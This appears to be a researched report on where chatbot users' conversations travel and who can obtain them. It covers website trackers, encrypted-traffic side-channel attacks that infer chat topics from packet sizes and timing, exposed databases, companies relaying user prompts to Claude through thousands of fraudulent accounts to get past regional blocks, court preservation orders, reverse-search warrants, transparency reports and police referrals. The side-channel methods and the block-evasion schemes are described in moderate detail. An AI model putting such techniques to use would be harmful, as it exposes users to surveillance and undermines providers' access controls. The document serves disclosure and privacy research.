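In early 2026, Christakis told the IAPP that European enforcement was at an impasse. He contrasted it with South Korea, where DeepSeek cooperated and restored its service within ten weeks, and noted that the South Korean regulator has ordered companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. European pressure did little to limit DeepSeek's popularity. Its worldwide downloads grew by 960% while regulators were most active.

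### Chinese and Western websites compared

For *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues inspected 20 chatbot websites, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. They opened a new account on each, typed "pregnancy test near me" and recorded the traffic in Chrome. They then searched the traffic for the prompt, the answer and the account holder's details, including scrambled or encoded versions. Seventeen sites contacted at least one outside company.

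Kimi's website put the prompt in the page title, and an advertising tag sent the title to Google. If the site did the same with a question about 1989, an American advertising company would receive a question the user had asked a Chinese chatbot. However, Kimi blocks many such questions, and the study does not show whether a blocked prompt would still appear in the title.

DeepSeek's site passed an identifier for the chat to an outside company, but not the prompt or the user's name. Claude's site sent Intercom, which supplies its customer-support tool, a keyword from the prompt and the user's name and email address. Anthropic's policy discloses a broad set of such recipients. Three smaller services (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable parts of the conversation to a Microsoft tool that records what visitors see on a page. SeaArt, which isn't Russian, also sent chat identifiers to Yandex,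 a Russian company.

On these measurements, DeepSeek's website exposed less to outside companies than Claude's did, even though DeepSeek stores the chats in China. Seven of the services offered private modes, in which Jazlan and colleagues found no chat content or user identities going to outside companies. DeepSeek and Kimi had no such mode. The comparison used a single prompt and covered websites, not phone apps. It left out Doubao, GigaChat and Yandex's chatbot.

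### What a watcher on the line can infer

An internet provider carries everything its customers send and receive, and a government can order it to monitor those customers. TLS encryption stops the provider from reading a question, but the provider can still see each packet's size and timing.

The common forms of TLS encryption hide the words of a message but add only a small fixed amount to its length. Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces as the model writes it, so the sizes of the packets follow the lengths of the words. The time between packets also varies, because models produce some passages faster than others. Answers to similar questions tend to have similar patterns of packet sizes and timing. A program that has seen enough examples can learn to recognise these patterns, which lets someone watching the encrypted traffic learn about the question. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient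 Language Model Inference* (2024) compares this to working out which web page someone is viewing from their encrypted traffic.

In 2024, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used packet sizes to reconstruct 27% of chatbot answers and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for many AI services, added a defence after the researchers reported the problem.

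*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether a watcher could pick out chats on one chosen topic. The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and put each version to 28 models 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained programs to spot the money-laundering chats from packet sizes and timing alone, and tested them on wordings the programs had not seen.

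The score in the table below combines the share of target chats that a program found with the share of its alarms that were correct. Guessing would score about 50%. McDonald and Bar Or also projected results for a case where only one chat in 10,000 was about the target topic. The fourth column gives the largest share of target chats that a program could find in that case without a false alarm.

| Model | Company running it | Score | Share found without a false alarm (projected) | Defence reported by November 2025 |
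|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 100.0% | 50% | Yes, September |
| Grok 3 mini | xAI | 99.9% | 50% | Yes, August |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 99.4% | 50% | None reported |
| Qwen2.5 Plus | Alibaba | 99.1% | 20% | None reported |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 98.6% | 50% | Yes, August |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 91.2% | 5% | None reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 84.0% | 5% | None reported |
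| Nova Pro | Amazon | 77.5% | None | None reported |

The projected figures are less reliable than the scores. Even if a program had raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true rate of false alarms could still be about one in 3,900. At that rate, a watcher who monitored 10,000 unrelated chats and one on the target topic would get two or three false alarms and might miss the relevant chat. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a plainer account of the study, also warns that the figures are projections limited by the amount and variety of the data. It still calls the threat practical, and lists protest, banned material, elections and journalism as topics an oppressive government might look for.

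OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft added defences after the study had taken all its measurements but before it came out. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each piece of an answer to disguise its size. In a test on one model that Microsoft hosts, this lowered the score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, but the researchers considered the remaining risk too small to matter in practice with current methods. Some other companies, which the paper does not name, declined to act or did not reply. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already sent several words at a time, probably for other reasons, which made the patterns harder to read but did not remove them. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of setting up a chatbot service and found full defences in only one.

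More recent work confirms that encrypted traffic still reveals something about a chat, though not necessarily the subject of a question. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sorted encrypted chats into six categories with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. But the categories were broad kinds of task, such as summarising or writing code, and every chat in the test belonged to one of them. The researchers also ran the models on their own machine instead of recording traffic from a commercial service.

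None of these experiments used a question about history. On services that give a stock reply, forbidden questions might even be easier to spot than questions about money laundering. When NPR asked DeepSeek about Tiananmen, it answered, "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." Identical sentences produce packets of much the same size each time unless the company disguises them. Someone monitoring the traffic who recognised the pattern would know that the user had asked a forbidden question, but not which one.

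The Chinese state has little need for such guesswork when people use DeepSeek, since it can demand the log. The technique would be more useful to a government that can monitor internet traffic but doesn't control the chatbot company. Russia's security service can't simply order OpenAI to hand over a conversation, but it can monitor Russian internet providers, which know which customer each connection belongs to. Someone who chose a foreign chatbot to keep a question about 1939 from the authorities could still reveal its topic through their traffic. A probable topic would be poor evidence of an offence in court, but it might be enough for the police to decide whose phone to search.

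Shortly after Microsoft's announcement, iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack in practice. This is only mildly reassuring, because recording passing traffic leaves no trace that the user or the chatbot company could find.

### Beyond the first server

Inspectors can follow a question only to the server where it first arrives. When NowSecure looked up a Volcengine address, it found a server apparently in the United States, on an American telecoms company's network. Volcengine could forward data from there to China, or let staff in China read it, without changing the phone's traffic.

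Finding that data is stored on a server in China does not prove that officials read it. At the end of January 2025, there were no public reports of Chinese officials using DeepSeek to obtain Americans' personal information, according to *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data*, an NPR report published by Michigan Public. American privacy experts did not know what happened to the data after it reached China. South Korea's regulator used DeepSeek's documents to trace prompts as far as Volcano, but it had no power to ask the Chinese police for their documents.

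## Exposed databases and conversations forwarded to other companies

Traffic recordings show what is sent to a company's server, but not what the company stores there. Outsiders usually learn that only when the company makes a mistake, as DeepSeek did in January 2025 when it let strangers read its logs. Leaks are the most direct evidence of what chatbot companies store, but they are a haphazard sample because they cover only the records someone left unprotected. A newer kind of evidence comes from Anthropic, which in September 2026 accused three Chinese companies of feeding their users' conversations to Anthropic's model, Claude.

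### DeepSeek's open database

Wiz, a cloud security company, announced on 29 January 2025 that anyone on the internet could open a DeepSeek database without a password. Its researchers found the database within minutes of starting to check which of DeepSeek's systems were publicly accessible. The database ran on ClickHouse, a program for storing and searching large volumes of log entries. A visitor could type commands into a browser and read the results, and according to Wiz could have taken full control of the database.

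The exposed DeepSeek database held more than a million log entries, the oldest dated 6 January. The entries recorded the time, the internal service involved and a lot of plain text. In that text Wiz saw chat history, details of how the company had set up its servers, and secret keys that let programs use DeepSeek's systems. Wiz did not report the number of chats, and it can't be worked out from the number of entries, because one exchange can generate many entries and many entries in a log like this contain no conversation.

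The database's entries went back about three weeks, but DeepSeek may have exposed them for only part of that time. Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, told Reuters that DeepSeek closed the database less than an hour after Wiz contacted the company. He also thought the database was so easy to find that others had probably found it too. An intelligence service that found it before Wiz did could have obtained the records without asking DeepSeek for them.

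DeepSeek's privacy policy allowed it to keep what users typed. The database showed that it did so, in readable form, in a technical log as well as in the list of chats that users see. A user who deleted a chat from that list could not tell whether the copy in the log was deleted too.

Wiz looked only as far as it needed to establish the problem, and it published no users' prompts. Its researchers told Wired that the prompts they saw were in Chinese. Some of those they didn't see may have concerned 1989, but Wiz reported none that did. Its description also doesn't mention a field for a filter's results, which would have helped settle whether DeepSeek stores flags. The omission isn't strong evidence that no such field existed, because Wiz described only the most revealing columns.

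A year later, in January 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported a much larger leak from Chat & Ask AI. The app, made by the Istanbul company Codeway, sells access to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and passes users' prompts on to them. Because its database was misconfigured, a security researcher could read about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Codeway fixed the fault within hours of hearing about it.

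If a user in Ankara had asked this app about the deportation of the Armenians in 1915, the question would have gone to an American model, and a Turkish company would have kept a copy. A Turkish prosecutor could seek that copy without help from an American court, so an app of this kind can remove much of the legal protection that users might expect from an American chatbot.

### Shared chats in search results

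Users published the next group of chats, often without realising it. In July 2025 Fast Company found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations through Google. The users had created a link to share each chat and ticked a box to make it "discoverable", with small print explaining that it could appear in web searches. OpenAI quickly withdrew the option, called it a short-lived experiment and worked to remove the pages from search results. 404 Media reported that a researcher had by then copied close to 100,000 shared chats.

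Pressing the share button in Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, created a page that search engines could index. Users got no warning of this and had no box to tick to allow it. In August 2025, Forbes found that Google had indexed more than 370,000 of these pages.

The shared pages left out the account name, but the text often identified the user. Henk van Ess, a Dutch investigative researcher, read about 500 of the ChatGPT conversations. In one, an Arabic-speaking user had asked for a story about how Egypt's president had wronged the Egyptian people. Egypt imprisons people for such criticism, and van Ess thought the contents could easily identify the user.

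These pages show little about what companies keep on their servers. They matter more under memory laws that punish only public statements, because anyone who searches for the right words can find an indexed page, including a prosecutor without a warrant. OpenAI could remove its own pages but not the copies others had made.

### A data set for training a censor

In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked data set of about 133,000 examples for teaching a language model to recognise sensitive text. A security researcher who uses the name NetAskari had found it in an unprotected database on a Baidu server. The newest entries dated from December 2024. Nobody has established who built it. Baidu rents server space to customers, and TechCrunch found no sign that Baidu itself was involved.

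The instructions in it told a model to mark anything sensitive in politics, social life or military affairs, and to label the most urgent material "highest priority". The examples included complaints about corrupt police officers, reports of rural poverty and a great deal of material about Taiwan. Political satire was a separate category, with specific mention of historical analogies that comment on "current political figures".

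That last rule would apply even to questions that contradict no official narrative. No Chinese law forbids discussing how the Chongzhen Emperor, the last Ming ruler to govern from Beijing, worked hard and still lost his empire. But in 2023 a Chinese publisher recalled a biography of him, apparently because readers saw a resemblance to Xi Jinping. A model trained on this data might well flag a student's question about why such a diligent emperor failed. A keyword list would probably miss it, because the sensitive part is a comparison that the question doesn't state.

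The data set's stated purpose was "public opinion work". Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation Article 19 told TechCrunch that the phrase usually refers to censorship and propaganda overseen by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This makes a link to the state likely but doesn't prove one, because private platforms in China also have to censor their users. The examples looked like news and online comment rather than chatbot prompts. They are good evidence that somebody wanted a model to do this sorting, but there is no evidence in them that anybody ran it on chat logs.

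### Anthropic's accusation of September 2026

Anthropic's accusation in February 2026 was about distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, reported that some of the prompts that reached Claude came from the Chinese companies' own customers, which is of more concern to ordinary users.

In the clearest case, Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed Claude's replies to users who believed that Kimi had written them. Moonshot also saved at least some of these exchanges to train its own models. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so Moonshot used thousands of fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan.

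DeepSeek was more selective about whose requests it forwarded, according to Anthropic. It checked incoming requests for signs that they came from a coding tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode, tagged the people using one, and forwarded requests from some of them to Claude. If this is right, DeepSeek can sort live requests by a feature of their text and treat selected users differently without their noticing. Anthropic does not suggest that DeepSeek selected anyone for their politics.

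The phone maker Xiaomi answered users with its own model, MiMo, but saved the full requests and responses and later replayed them through Claude to produce training data. It had offered one version of MiMo in a free trial, which it then extended, and most of the replaying began as the trial was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi ran the trial to collect conversations. That may be so, though companies also commonly use free trials to launch products.

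| Company | Customer requests sent to Claude | Whose answer the customer saw | Accounts used | All exchanges Anthropic attributes to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 in ten days | Claude's | 5,380 | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | No figure | Claude's, for selected users | No figure | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000, replayed afterwards | MiMo's | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April 2026 |

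For Moonshot and DeepSeek, the figures in the last column cover everything that Anthropic counts as part of the campaign. That probably includes many prompts the companies wrote themselves, so the number of forwarded chats is probably lower. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) states that all seven Chinese companies in the report had relayed customers' requests, but Anthropic makes that claim only about the three in the table.

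### What the conversations contained

A coding tool lets a model read and edit files on a developer's computer, so a single request can include far more than the user typed. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company exposed the code and working login credentials of several Chinese companies while using Kimi to build an internal system. An employee of a Chinese technology company gave DeepSeek internal documents on the company's most important AI programme, including its specifications, organisation chart and strategic aims. Someone doing IT work with data from a Russian agency linked to the defence ministry exposed credentials for a government database. Other forwarded requests came from people building or using surveillance systems for the Chinese police and, probably, the army.

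Xiaomi's replayed sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages. Many of these users had reached MiMo through routing services, which offer models from many developers through one account and are popular in the United States and Europe. Anthropic saw no indication that Americans' data was exposed.

To do any of this, the companies must have kept whole conversations and used them for a second purpose. Their policies allow training on chats, so the reuse was less surprising than sending the text to a foreign competitor. DeepSeek had already admitted passing Korean users' prompts to another Chinese company, which makes the newer accusation easier to believe.

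Anthropic says in its general account that companies rerouted requests without users' knowledge or permission, but in the section on Moonshot it concedes that it does not know whether Moonshot notified its customers. Even if Moonshot's contracts had a general clause about outside suppliers, a Kimi user could not have seen from the screen that an American company was answering.

### Where a forwarded question would end up

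If Moonshot had forwarded the question "How many people were killed in Beijing on 4 June 1989?" to Anthropic, at least two companies would have had it. Moonshot could have linked it to the user's phone number. Anthropic would have received it through one of the fraudulent accounts, so it would have learned little about the user unless the prompt contained personal details. Deleting the chat in Kimi would not have deleted Anthropic's copy, which American authorities could demand under American law.

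Anthropic's staff could evidently learn a good deal about users from their words. While investigating abuse, they worked out one user's occupation, type of employer and task, and judged that another was "likely affiliated" with the Chinese army. They published no names. In a passage on biological research, Anthropic says that AI providers gain a view of real-world use "that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". It shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", and decides for itself when that is.

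Chinese companies also obtain conversations with American models. People in China who want to use these models often go through resellers, called "transfer stations", that get round Anthropic's regional blocks. According to Anthropic, these resellers often save the exchanges without telling users, and some sell them. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts bought from such resellers. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offers only Anthropic and OpenAI models and doesn't disclose who owns it.

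Someone in Shanghai who distrusts Kimi's account of 1989 might ask Claude through a reseller, and the question could then end up in the files of a Chinese developer subject to Chinese law. The developer would probably receive the text without the customer's name, but the reseller may know how the customer paid. Anthropic mentions no case in which a state obtained a conversation this way.

### How far to trust the account

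Anthropic competes with all of these companies, and it has not published the forwarded requests or the account records that others would need to check its attributions. Jacob Klein, its head of threat research, told Bloomberg that Anthropic also uses distillation to improve its own models and objects only to unauthorised distillation, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026).

On the other hand, Anthropic was in a good position to know what arrived on its own servers. It could be wrong about who sent a request, or about whether a real customer had written it. But a developer is unlikely to have made up an engineer's session full of working passwords as a training prompt. The accusation also embarrassed Anthropic a little, since it meant that millions of exchanges had got past its blocks.

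None of the cases Anthropic describes involves a question about history. Most concern programming or other technical work, which is what the companies wanted Claude for. A history question typed into DeepSeek's ordinary app would not have matched the tagging Anthropic describes. How Moonshot chose requests is unknown, and Anthropic describes only two Moonshot customers, though there were almost 300,000 requests, so some history questions may have been forwarded without being reported.

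The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data* also relays Anthropic's February claim about censorship-safe answers. Neither that claim nor these cases support the conclusion that DeepSeek was forwarding its users' political questions, and DeepSeek could easily have written the queries for censorship-safe answers itself.

Forwarding also complicates tests of what Chinese models will say, because a researcher who questions Kimi may be getting answers from Claude. Forwarding probably did not distort the results of Quelle and colleagues much. Kimi K3 kept claims critical of China intact far less often than Claude did, so Claude can't have answered many of the prompts sent to Kimi.

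### The Chinese regulator steps in

According to 林, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not reply to its questions, which were sent outside office hours. Xiaomi appears to have made no public statement.

The Chinese government answered more readily, at least in public. *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*, a report by the Hong Kong broadcaster Now財經台, says the foreign ministry responded that it firmly opposed distorting the facts to smear China. It also quotes the commerce ministry, which called the distillation charges baseless in fact and law. According to 冯 (2026), in *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责，商务部：美方指控于事无凭，于法无据*, the commerce ministry made that statement on 9 September, the day before Anthropic's report, in answer to a joint notice by the FBI and two other American agencies. That notice was about copying American models, so the commerce ministry had not yet addressed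 the claim about users' data.

Chinese readers could learn of that claim at home from the business publication Caixin, which put the leaking of Chinese users' data in the headline of its 12 September report, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (杜, 2026).

Ten days later, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the Cyberspace Administration was investigating, citing people with knowledge of the investigation. The regulator summoned all seven companies that Anthropic had named but soon concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in the report, as one of the article's reporters, Jing Yang, explained. Alibaba, which according to Anthropic ran by far the largest distillation campaign, was not the focus. The regulator was evidently more concerned about the data that had left China than about the copying of an American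 model.

Officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff to judge how serious the leak was, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency relaying Western coverage. They reportedly feared that sensitive military, police and company data had reached the Americans. Such an inquiry could also benefit ordinary users, since China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid providers from unlawfully passing prompts to others. But none of the coverage mentions the regulator wanting to protect users' privacy.

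The Cyberspace Administration also polices what chatbots may say. In July 2026 it had announced the first results of a separate campaign against abuses in AI applications, which involved DeepSeek among others, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application over data security*. To find out what DeepSeek and Moonshot had leaked, its officials would probably have to examine some of the forwarded conversations or have the companies sort them. That would show users' prompts to the body that enforces the official account of 1989. No report says that officials read any chats or took an interest in anyone who had written one.

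Stan reported that the investigation was still open on 22 September, with no decision on penalties, and that neither company had commented publicly. No outcome appears to have become public since. The regulator can order a product withdrawn without going to court, so a decision may not produce a judgment or a file that outsiders could read.

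## Court orders, police requests and transparency reports

Most of what is known about how lawyers and police obtain chatbot logs comes from American courts, which publish far more of their work than Chinese regulators do. The most complete record is from a copyright lawsuit unrelated to politics or history.

### The order to keep deleted chats

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI for training its models on Times articles without permission, and other news publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to know whether users who got ChatGPT to reproduce articles were especially likely to delete those chats. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

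OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but a court order stopped it from doing so for many users. According to Lightcap (2025), in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, the order covered people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most businesses that used the API. It did not affect Enterprise and Edu accounts, or API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stores those customers' text. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, pointed out that the order also covered temporary chats.

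The duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under a deal between OpenAI and the publishers. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep saving data from accounts the Times had flagged (Willison, *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, 2025).

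That October, Lightcap said the remaining store held limited data from April to September 2025 and that only a small legal and security team could access it. The April date probably reflects the 30-day rule, since a chat deleted in mid-April was still on the servers when Wang issued the order. Lightcap gave no date for erasing the store.

Suppose a user in Vienna and a user in Istanbul both asked ChatGPT in June 2025 whether the deportation of the Armenians was a genocide, and both deleted the chat. After the deal, OpenAI could erase its copy of the Vienna chat but not the Istanbul one. Neither user was a party to the case or had done anything to attract the court's attention.

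The case showed that a court can stop a service from deleting chats for most of its users at once, including questions they had asked before the order. Only text that OpenAI had never stored remained out of reach. The case does not suggest that OpenAI had lied about deletion. The publishers asked for the order because they believed that OpenAI was erasing chats, and OpenAI fought it for the same reason.

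Lightcap also promised that OpenAI would use the saved chats only to meet "legal obligations". A valid search warrant creates a legal obligation too, so the promise would probably not have stopped the police from obtaining the chats.

### The 20 million chats

The publishers also asked to read 120 million chats, then settled for a random sample of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) dates the sample to between December 2022 and November 2024, so it cannot have come from the deleted chats that OpenAI saved under the May 2025 order. The sample left out business and API customers.

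OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang refused, and in January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld Wang's decision. Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* reports that both judges thought chats without copied articles could still matter to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. By then the publishers were also asking for millions of the deleted chats.

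According to the National Law Review, Wang relied on three safeguards for users' privacy: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted what the lawyers could do with the text. A critical commentary, *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, dismissed the removal of identifying details as a safeguard, because researchers have often traced supposedly anonymous data back to people. Publishers' lawyers have no reason to look for a user whose aunt was a student in Beijing in 1989, and the court could punish them if they did. The risk to that user would be greater if someone stole the files.

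OpenAI offered to search the sample for every chat involving a newspaper, so it could presumably also find every chat about a massacre.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the news outlets accused OpenAI of hiding evidence and asked for sanctions, according to O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (2026).

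On 4 September 2026, both sides asked Stein to decide central questions without a trial. By then, OpenAI had counted 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the parties were still waiting for a ruling at the start of November.

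### Warrants for prompts

Police normally ask for the chats of a person they have already identified. In the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data, the government instead had some prompts and wanted to identify the user. Brewster (2025) described the warrant in the Forbes article *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data* after a court in Maine unsealed it in October 2025. While chatting with an undercover agent, the unknown administrator of several child abuse sites had mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers. The government gave OpenAI this information and asked for the records of whoever had typed the prompts. The prompts seemed unrelated to the crimes, according to Gizmodo's *DHS asks OpenAI to unmask user behind ChatGPT prompts*.

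Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this a "reverse search" because it uses a person's words to find their name. Abdalla wrote for the Global Network Initiative, a body of technology companies, academics and rights groups, and considers this request properly limited but thinks the technique could be abused.

The request was limited because the agent had particular prompts from one particular user. The same technique applied to the question "How many people were killed in Beijing on 4 June 1989?" could return every account that had asked it. No publicly known warrant has demanded that a chatbot company name everyone who raised a topic, but there is a close precedent in web search. After a fatal arson attack in Denver in 2020, police obtained a warrant for Google users who had looked up the address of the house.

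The FBI has also used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. The FBI already knew who the suspect was, so this was not a reverse search (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2026).

In August 2026, The Washington Post found chats cited in 12 public court cases over two years. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* reports this count and adds that the true number is probably higher, since much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public. In one civil case, a teenager sued four social media companies over addiction and mental health problems, and the companies' lawyers obtained the teenager's ChatGPT history, which included a question about what a father had meant by a remark about a possible settlement.

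Police can often find the conversations on a phone without going to the company, so the number of requests to providers understates how often investigators read chats.

### What the request reports count

OpenAI and Anthropic publish half-yearly figures on government requests. A content request, usually a search warrant, seeks prompts, answers or files. A non-content request, often a subpoena, seeks details such as a name, an email address or payment information. OpenAI's figures for 2025 and earlier come from its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, and its most recent ones come from its *Trust & transparency* page, which shows only the number of requests. Anthropic's 2025 figures come from its *Government Requests Report*.

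| Company and period | Type of request | Received | Data disclosed | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | Content | 13 | 10 | 17 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | Non-content | 57 | 43 | 114 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | Content | 75 | 62 | 84 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | Non-content | 224 | 146 | 307 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Content | 146 | Not shown | Not shown |
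| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Non-content | 620 | Not shown | Not shown |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | Content | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | Non-content | 20 | 7 | 55 |

The figures in the last column aren't quite comparable because OpenAI counts only the accounts whose data it disclosed, while Anthropic appears to count every account that a request covered.

OpenAI received 794 requests in the first half of 2026, including 28 emergency requests. That is about eleven times as many as in the second half of 2024, but still only roughly one request for every million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. TechSpot reports that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, but that figure covers only content requests. OpenAI also disclosed data from 307 accounts in response to non-content requests, though some accounts may be counted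 in both totals.

In that half-year, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of content requests and 65% of non-content requests. It granted only one of the ten emergency requests, which police make without the usual legal process when they believe someone is in danger. The remaining cases were not necessarily refusals, because a company may have no data that matches a request.

Anthropic also received seven requests to preserve data while an agency obtained a warrant or subpoena. It had reported no requests of any kind for the first half of 2025. Its *Transparency Hub* (2026), updated in July, listed nothing later than December 2025.

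Neither company's report for late 2025 breaks requests down by country or subject, so readers can't tell whether Turkey made any or whether any concerned political speech. Google has long published the requests it receives by country, but it has traditionally counted its services together, so a demand for someone's Gemini chats would not stand out from the far more numerous demands for email. Google's figures don't give the subject either.

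A foreign government's request would also have to meet the company's own conditions. The policy OpenAI has applied since January 2026 requires valid legal process and sets a human rights test for foreign requests (OpenAI, 2025). The published totals do not show how often a government has failed that test.

Requests about political speech could come from American agencies too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes agencies sending administrative subpoenas to online platforms while investigating people who had criticised the government or attended protests. The immigration agency ICE sent nearly 500 administrative subpoenas to Meta, Google and Twitter between 2018 and 2020, though not all concerned speech, and it withdrew some after users or companies objected. These cases involved social media, not chatbots. A similar subpoena to OpenAI would appear in its transparency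 report only as one more non-content request.

### What American secrecy rules hide

A judge can seal a warrant and forbid the company to tell the user. Anthropic promises to notify users of government requests unless it believes the law prohibits this or there is an emergency, so a user who has received no notice may still have been the subject of a request. The Maine warrant was secret until a court unsealed it, which is why Stanford CIS (2025) stressed "known" in the phrase "first known". OpenAI had already received 13 content requests in the second half of 2024, when no federal warrant for its users' chats was publicly known.

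Federal law allows companies to publish the number of national security demands they receive only as a range, and the lowest range includes zero. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 demands, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. The top of that range is more than three times the 75 content requests it reported as an exact figure. Anthropic uses a narrower range but has to publish it a year late. It reported between 0 and 99 demands for 2024.

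The ranges that older companies report can at least rule out zero. Snap, which runs Snapchat, reported between 250 and 499 national security demands in a six-month period, covering at least 1,500 account identifiers. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish exact numbers, but a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2023.

### When the company goes to the police

Providers also report users without being asked. By far the most common reports concern child sexual abuse material, which American law requires companies to report when they find it. OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports to the national clearing house in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic sent 15,079.

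Reports about possible violence are rarer and leave more to the company's judgement. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), staff who review a flagged chat may ban the user, dismiss the flag or refer a serious case for further investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

A mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada in February 2026 drew scrutiny to that threshold. OpenAI had flagged and banned the attacker's account in June 2025. According to The Next Web (2026), about a dozen employees had reviewed the chats and some had recommended calling the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. The attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public.

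O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to a Canadian minister that the company had loosened its criteria for contacting the police in the preceding months. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI would report them. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria. The company also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact.

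Between July and September 2026, OpenAI referred over 200 cases to the police or other law enforcement agencies (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is more than the 146 content requests it received from governments in the previous six months. OpenAI did not disclose how many referrals led to charges, which countries received them or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It promised to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including any of those details.

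Rijo describes a case in which OpenAI reported a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer was accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He denies guilt and spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the prompts and not ChatGPT's replies. Missing replies would also matter for a question about history. A student might ask "Why did the Soviet Union invade Poland?" in response to something the chatbot had just written, and an investigator who saw only the prompt would not know that.

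The published rules give OpenAI no reason to report a politically sensitive question about history. OpenAI says it aims to allow historical questions about violence, but its filters may still flag some of them. In October 2026 the company announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) covers this limit alongside new restrictions on weapons information for teenagers. OpenAI presumably means shootings and bombings by individuals, not massacres by armies, but software that screens for interest in mass killing could flag questions about either. An employee might then read a chat about Tiananmen before dismissing the flag.

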